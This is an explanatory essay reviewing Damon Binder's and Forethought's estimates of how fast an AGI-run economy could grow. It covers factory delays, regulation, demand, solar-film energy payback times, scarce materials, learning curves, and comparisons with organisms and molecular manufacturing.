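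Converting existing buildings into factories would save a few months at most, because most buildings are still in use and many of the empty ones are homes, which are poorly suited to manufacturing.

These times count from when machines can do all the work, which may be well after AGI arrives. Before then, someone has to develop reliable robots and make the first few million. If that took three years, the first doubling of energy production would come seven or eight years after AGI, too late to count as quick.

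In a simpler calculation, Binder treats the automated industry as a separate sector funded by the rest of the economy. If the United States invested 13% of its GDP in it every year, roughly what it now spends on buildings and equipment, total output would double in about five years. If it invested only 0.1%, doubling would take about 12 years. Investing 130 times less adds only seven years because the new sector soon funds its own growth.

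### Choosing methods to suit robots

Companies chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. With robots, labour would be cheap and machines would be worth more, because each could help make other machines. Binder therefore also calculates how fast the economy could grow if it changed its methods but used no new technology.

The most certain gain comes from removing things that only people need, such as offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments. This alone raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, accounting for construction delays. Factories could also use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for most of its life, so there is little point in paying for durability.

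Other gains come from using more labour and less machinery. American industry has mostly done the opposite over the past seventy years. A steel mill in 1947 might have had fifty workers, while a modern one has five and much more equipment per tonne of steel. The modern mill is better when people do the work, but the old one might be better in an economy with abundant robots. Binder finds that the American economy's maximum self-reproduction rate has more than halved since 1947. He uses a program to choose the best method for each of 97 products from tables for five years, the earliest being 1947.

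Combining these changes, he puts the maximum growth rate at between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This is less certain than his earlier result. He doesn't know whether engineers could make equipment as cheap and short-lived as his higher figures require. Comparing goods made seventy years apart is also hard, and he hasn't recalculated how quickly the new methods would use up natural resources.

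Delays also matter more as growth gets faster. With a half-year delay, doubling a from 0.8 to 1.6 in the delay formula raises g by only about two thirds, from 0.59 to 0.98. To double g, a would have to rise to more than two and a half times its original value.

### Specialised parts

A dollar's worth of machinery in an input-output table could be a simple lathe or part of the most complex machine in a chip factory. The tables average over both, so the model could miss a shortage of something that few factories can make. Binder's equipment data are coarser still, covering only about 70 broad groups of industries, so he gives each of his 398 industries its group's ratio of capital to output.

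In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that the most likely bottleneck was advanced computer chips, because they are very complex to make and new factories take a long time to build. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that starting more chip factories early would make up for the delay. He conceded that he hadn't studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck "hidden within a larger sector".

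His first answer isn't enough by itself, because if every robot needs a chip, a shortage of chips can idle robots worth far more than the chips. How much this matters depends on which chips are scarce. Another reader thought it might be hard to expand production of the most advanced chips quickly but much easier to make more of the older kinds. AI might run less efficiently on older chips, which would raise its cost without stopping growth. The same question arises for any product that a few companies make with knowledge they don't share, and using the model to answer it would require much more detailed data.

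### Jobs that machines can't do

Binder assumes full automation, but he argues that a few remaining human jobs wouldn't matter much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it. Production could then grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and he expects that by then AI would probably have worked out how to automate the rest.

The arithmetic is right, and it weakens Timothy B. Lee's argument that automation will stop at 95–99% of the work in many jobs. Automating that much would still allow output to grow 20- to 100-fold. But growth on that scale would require nearly the whole workforce to learn the remaining jobs and move to where the work is. If the last task is repairing underground drills, an accountant in Chicago would have to retrain and move before being much help. A shortage of people with particular skills could therefore slow growth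 long before output had risen 20-fold.

There is also historical evidence that a fixed set of automated tasks holds back growth, because better machines help less and less while people still have to do everything else. Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, estimate that American business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if it had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with its existing machines improving as fast as they really did.

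Epoch AI finds that automating many tasks in less than about ten years could cause a short burst of explosive growth, even if people still had to do some of the work. The burst would end unless machines took over more of the remaining tasks.

### Regulation and consent

The model includes no permits, hearings or votes. When Binder estimates a separate delay for each industry, he explicitly assumes that AGI removes all the time spent on regulation.

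Longer delays alone wouldn't slow growth much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that raising the average delay for buildings from zero to two years lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 17. Companies could also apply for permits before buying materials, so waiting for approval would cost less than leaving a half-built factory idle.

Robots need land, water and power lines, and in most places someone has the right to withhold them. Delays slow exponential growth, but if the authorities approve only a fixed number of new factories each year, growth stops being exponential, however quickly each one goes up.

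Binder accepts that regulation would slow growth but thinks growth would be very hard to stop. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring state. If the United States held back, China might not, and even an agreement between the two would leave every other country free to go ahead. In Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he also discusses why he thinks competition makes restraint unstable. His simpler growth model partly supports him, because in it a small investment delays growth by years but doesn't prevent it.

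But that model assumes the small automated sector can buy whatever it needs from the rest of the economy. A small country that welcomed robots would probably still have to import chips and machine tools, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. Competition is a strong reason to doubt that every government would hold back for decades, but a weaker reason to expect fast growth in the first five years, when only a few countries would make the necessary machines.

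Binder also argues that the time companies would take to adopt AGI matters little, because a few more years are small compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair when estimating the date of an industrial explosion, but a few years could double the delay between AGI and the explosion.

### Saving and demand

Fast growth also requires people to reinvest much more than they do now. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. According to Binder, an automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people received.

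He expects reinvestment to be high because anyone who held back would soon fall behind. Suppose two countries start at the same size, and one reinvests everything and grows at a rate of 0.8 a year while the other reinvests only half. After two years, the first would produce about twice as much as the second. This is a good argument if governments fear each other or companies are fighting for market share, but a country that felt safe might prefer to enjoy its new wealth.

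Several readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted there would be enough customers. One asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if the economy doubled every month. Another pointed out that people who lost their wages to robots might not be able to afford the products.

People would want more goods than the first few doublings could supply. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. But many people might not be able to pay for those goods. If nearly all income went to robot owners, the economy would build what the owners wanted unless governments taxed them or gave other people a share. Owners or governments might want weapons or enormous monuments, as one reader suggested, and demand for those has no obvious limit. So growth could continue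 without many ordinary customers, but only if a few people wanted to keep building.

### Why do many economists expect so much less?

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. The two results are compatible, because Acemoglu estimates the effect of automating a small share of tasks, while Binder assumes machines do nearly all of them.

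Economists who make Binder's assumption often get similar results. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing models of AI and growth, find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even without automated research. Automating research as well would speed up growth further, but automating research alone might not transform the economy.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more cautious. It defines explosive growth as world output rising by at least 30% in a year, excluding inflation and recoveries from a crash. Binder's growth rate of 0.32, which allows for some consumption, would mean about 38% a year, just over that threshold. The review finds many plausible arguments against such growth and warns that the predictions apply economic models to conditions far outside those in which they have been tested. The same warning applies to Binder's work, because the tables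 describe how industries buy from each other when the economy grows by a few per cent a year, and he applies them to one that grows by 80%.

He also measures physical output rather than GDP, because he expects robots to make goods so cheap that their prices would no longer be a useful guide. An economy could double its tractor production in a year while official GDP grew much more slowly.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that even 3% growth is extremely hard for an advanced economy, and that the resources in use today couldn't support 30 times as much GDP. Binder would partly agree, since he expects oil to run short and today's technology to be out of date well before a 30-fold increase, which is about five doublings. But 3% is hard to sustain today partly because nobody can manufacture more workers, so past growth is a poor guide to what would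 happen after robots removed that limit.

In an interview with Fin Moorhouse on Forethought's podcast (2026), Binder says that predictions of slow growth amount to predictions that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. A reader who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented, fairly, that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but do very little to establish how likely it is. The model gives good reason to think that existing production methods would allow an economy without human workers to double every year or two, since even large errors in its estimates of costs and delays rarely push the doubling time past three years. To put a probability on an explosion, a forecaster would also need to estimate when robots will be able to do the last essential jobs, and how much growth governments and owners will want.

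## How much faster could new technology make that growth?

With existing production methods, an economy run by AGI could double every year or two, but AGI would presumably invent better methods. Estimates of how fast the economy could then grow are based on the energy needed to build a power supply, the history of falling costs, or the speed at which living things multiply. Most of these estimates are upper limits, so actual growth could be far slower.

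### The energy ceiling

Making anything takes energy, so an economy can't grow faster than its energy supply for long. A power supply's energy payback time is the time it takes to produce as much energy as went into building it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, it can supply the energy for one more panel every ten days.

If the payback time is T, the energy supply can grow at a rate of at most 1/T. A payback time of 10.4 days gives a maximum growth rate of 365/10.4, or about 35 per year. At that rate, the supply would double every 0.69 × 10.4 days, or about once a week.

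Today's solar panels are far from this. One reader of Forethought's essay on the industrial explosion cited payback times of one to four years and concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself. Another replied that no physical law requires it to take that long, since plants such as duckweed multiply far faster.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Damon Binder works out how short the payback time could get. He first calculates how much the need for energy slows growth with existing methods, assuming that robots do all the work, plants run almost nonstop and construction takes no time.

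| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| As today, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Electricity from today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Free energy | About 1.5 | 5.5 months |

Giving up fossil fuels would more than halve the growth rate, so better solar power would help a lot. But even free energy would only cut the doubling time to 5.5 months, because machine tools, steelworks and everything else would still take as long to reproduce. Growth much faster than that would need better versions of those too.

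### A power system designed for fast copying

Most of the material in an ordinary solar panel is there to help it survive about 25 years outdoors. Binder designs every part of his system to last one year, since durability matters little when growth is fast. If the number of panels doubled every month, only about one in 4,000 would be a year old.

His panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheets that farmers spread over soil. Machines would roll it out on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light well. The top layer catches visible light and the bottom one catches infrared. A square metre of film weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make. At a sunny site it delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates that much energy in 28 hours.

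Building the equipment that carries power to where people need it takes far more energy than making the film. Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for an aluminium line on steel towers. If the line is 1,000 kilometres long, the cables, converters and towers take nearly two thirds of the energy needed to build the whole system.

Binder chooses iron-air batteries to supply power at night. Charging turns iron ore into metal, which reacts with air again when the battery discharges. These batteries return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but iron ore takes very little energy to obtain. Batteries also let the power line run at a steady rate day and night. Without them, the line would need about 2.5 times as much conductor to carry the midday peak, so over long distances the batteries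 save more resources than they use.

Better chemistry could shorten the payback time further, from 10.4 days to 3.4 if producing every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. But the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that.

### Counting delays and factories

Making the materials for a solar panel uses energy days before the panel starts producing any. This delay slows growth, just as the time spent building a factory does. In Binder's design the delay averages 2.4 days, partly because a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning. This lowers the ceiling on growth from 35 a year to 29.

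Factories lower it more. Binder's aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes aluminium worth 62 terajoules of energy a year, so it must run for about 16 days to match the energy that went into it. Over a life of many years this cost would be negligible. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so the cost falls on a few weeks of output. Adding up all 36 processes, with g measured per day, gives

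g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The 154g term is the extra payback time due to factories. Solving for g gives 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. Allowing for the time it takes to build the factories lowers this to 16 a year, or a doubling every 16 days.

| Where and when people use the power | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time, counting factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot, by day | 1.7 days | 9.2 days |
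| On the spot, day and night | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 kilometres away, by day | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 kilometres away, day and night | 10.4 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that factories are next to each other. When Binder adds up to 12 days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

The factories are the weakest part of the calculation. Binder had Anthropic's Claude design the lightest plant for each process, and Claude estimated that most would take two or three weeks to build. Earlier in the series, he roughly guessed that robot crews would need three to six months to build most factories. With those times, the same calculation gives a doubling time of roughly 24 to 33 days instead of 16. The ceiling is still a doubling time of weeks, but in the six-month case the energy supply would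 grow about 45-fold while each factory was being built, and builders would have to plan for that from the start.

Several parts of the power system are also unproven. Tandem perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but nobody makes them on a large scale. Binder assumes 25% for panels that must survive a year of sun, rain and wind. The battery needs an iron-based catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. If that catalyst fails, using a simpler one would modestly lower the battery's efficiency, to about 50%.

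A film that lasted only three months wouldn't change the ceiling much either, because in a system that doubled every 16 days, about 98% of the film would be less than three months old. The short lifetime would matter much more in an economy that doubled once a year, which would have to replace its film several times between doublings.

### Which materials would run short?

The design uses some scarce elements. The table compares Binder's estimates of how much of each the design needs with reserves, the ore that companies could profitably mine today. The world uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts.

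| Element | Main use in the design | Size of system that would use up reserves |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Solar cells | 60 terawatts |
| Iodine | Solar cells | 70 terawatts |
| Tin | Solar cells | 480 terawatts |
| Nickel | Batteries | 540 terawatts |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 terawatts |

Caesium and iodine would run short after less than two doublings of today's energy supply. Companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks cells without caesium should be possible. By his figures, all known copper resources, including ore too poor to mine profitably today, would run out at about 1,700 terawatts, with solar film covering less than a third of the world's land. This contradicts his claim that copper would run short only once film covered most of the land, which would supply about 6,000 terawatts. Builders would have to replace much of the copper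 with aluminium well before then.

These figures count each tonne once. But everything in the system wears out after a year, so the system would need the same amount again every year unless factories recycled nearly all of it.

Land would also limit how long such growth could last. A system that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would cover all of the Earth's land in about four and a half months.

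### Would chips and machines keep up?

Binder doubts that mining or smelting would slow growth much, but he is more cautious about vehicles, robots and computer chips. Their supply chains are longer, and he finds their limits harder to work out from physics.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* reports that ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the finest chip patterns, can produce about 65 a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. Suppose that equipment with these lead times made up 1% of new capital in an economy that could otherwise double every 16 days. The delay formula for mines would then give a doubling time of about seven weeks for a 12-month lead time and more than nine weeks for an 18-month one. Chipmakers would also have to order about 200 times as many machines as they needed when they placed the order.

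AGI could probably shorten these lead times, and many industrial chips don't need ASML's best machines. But a product that makes up a tiny share of today's economy could still limit the growth of an economy that doubled every few weeks.

### How far do learning curves extend?

Learning curves give another way to estimate the effect of new technology. Costs usually fall by a steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles. In estimates collected by Forethought, halving the cost takes one to ten doublings in most industries, three in the economy as a whole and only 0.2 for computer chips. Forethought assumes it would take one to five for robots, and reasons that robots that are twice as easy to make would multiply twice as fast.

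Forethought then extends the curve as far as the Earth's energy supply would allow. If robots as efficient as a human body used 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, there could be 10^14 of them. People had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids at the time, so production would grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If the doubling time started at one year, it would fall to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the learning curve.

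The fastest result is absurd because robots on that curve would eventually double in about 0.03 seconds, less time than a radio signal takes to travel round the Earth. A system with a power supply like Binder's could not double even in a few hours. It would need about 22 hours, not counting any factories, even if it used its power on the spot and every material required only the thermodynamic minimum of energy.

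Forethought acknowledges that it left out factories and other equipment, which may improve more slowly. This omission matters a great deal. Robots can double 30 times from a tiny base, but the energy system can't, because it would go from 18 terawatts to 5% of sunlight in only about nine doublings. Over those nine doublings, the middle learning curve would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six weeks, and the slowest one to about three and a half months.

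Solar panels are the best evidence that a learning curve can last. *Radical Energy Abundance*, an essay whose author runs an energy company, says that costs have fallen by 30–40% with each doubling of production since 1970, while other estimates are closer to 20%. Production has grown more than a millionfold since then, but Forethought extrapolates to growth a thousand times larger.

A product's price can also fall much further than the time it takes to reproduce. Solar panels have become more than a hundred times cheaper since the 1970s, but their energy payback time has probably fallen only about tenfold, from around ten years to one. Some of the savings came from cheaper labour and loans, which wouldn't speed up an economy where robots already did all the work.

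Superintelligence might improve on the historical curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast AI 2027, argued in a reply to the essay that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve costs because it learns more from each unit. Tom Davidson answered that learning ten times as much from every robot would bring a large one-time gain, but costs would then fall along the same curve as before. Kokotajlo countered that engineers who understand physics can build a sound rope bridge at the first attempt, while people who don't might need a thousand failures. Davidson granted that superintelligence might find better ways of learning, and that the gains could look like a permanently steeper curve. No existing data could settle this, because every known learning curve comes from human engineers.

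### What do fruit flies and rats show?

Forethought also looks at how fast organisms multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are probably too simple to build an industrial economy. Fruit flies have brains, and their populations can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that days or weeks is a reasonable upper bound on how fast robots could multiply.

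A reader objected that evolution doesn't find the fastest possible design, just as a cheetah's top speed isn't the limit for vehicles. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was the wrong term, but added that the estimate could also be too optimistic because fruit flies can't rebuild an economy.

Neither animal collects its own energy. A fruit fly eats fruit that a plant took weeks or months to grow, so its doubling time leaves out the time spent collecting energy, which is what limits Binder's system. Organisms that live on sunlight are a fairer comparison, and Binder notes that the fastest algae double every couple of hours in good conditions. This is strong evidence that no law of nature requires a solar-powered system to take a year to collect the energy used to build it. But algae can't generate electricity, send energy over long distances or hold up a roof, and they shade each other as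 they multiply.

Another reader proposed using the flies directly. AI would design fly-like creatures that doubled in number every two days and then merged into large biological robots. In 100 days, a thousand creatures weighing a milligram each would multiply into enough tissue for ten billion robots of 100 kilograms. Davidson doubted that millions of small animals could merge this way. Food would also be a problem, because in the last two days the creatures would have to gain half a billion tonnes, about a sixth of the weight of the world's annual grain harvest.

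### What would molecular manufacturing add?

Small machines can work very fast, and Drexler's one-kilogram factory would make its own mass in about an hour. But it would also need a power supply. If each kilogram of product takes 40 megajoules, roughly enough to turn carbon dioxide into carbon and cover the factory's waste heat, the factory would need about 11 kilowatts to run at that rate. That is the average output of 280 square metres of Binder's film.

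That much film weighs about 28 kilograms. To double, the factory would have to make one kilogram of factory and 28 kilograms of film, which would take 29 hours, or about 20 if each new piece started work immediately. Nearly all of that time would go into making film, so copying the factory ten times faster would hardly help. Thinner film would help, but the system would still have to wait for daylight and gather carbon from air that contains very little of it.

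Binder reaches a similar conclusion. A molecular manufacturing economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still take weeks to double, because its batteries and cables would be subject to the same physical limits as any others. If it did everything locally, the thickness of the film would limit how fast it could grow, and he can't rule out doubling in several days on energy grounds alone.

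### From ceilings to forecasts

Binder's solar design assumes decades of engineering advances, but the growth ceiling doesn't depend on when they happen. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, he also points out that his faster growth rates assume automated labour. AGI might make those advances sooner, but showing that a film survives a year outdoors could still take a year unless engineers find a faster test they can trust.

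Learning curves also make little difference at first. Binder expects the first doubling of energy production to take four to five years with existing methods, and one doubling cuts costs by only about a fifth on the curve for the whole economy. Robots would get cheaper much sooner because so few have been built so far, but they are a small part of what an automated economy has to build.

Cheap solar film could still help within the first few years, because electricity is the slowest major industry to expand in Binder's model. In an economy without fossil fuels, and with everything else as it is today, the film could at most cut the doubling time from 17 months to about five and a half months.
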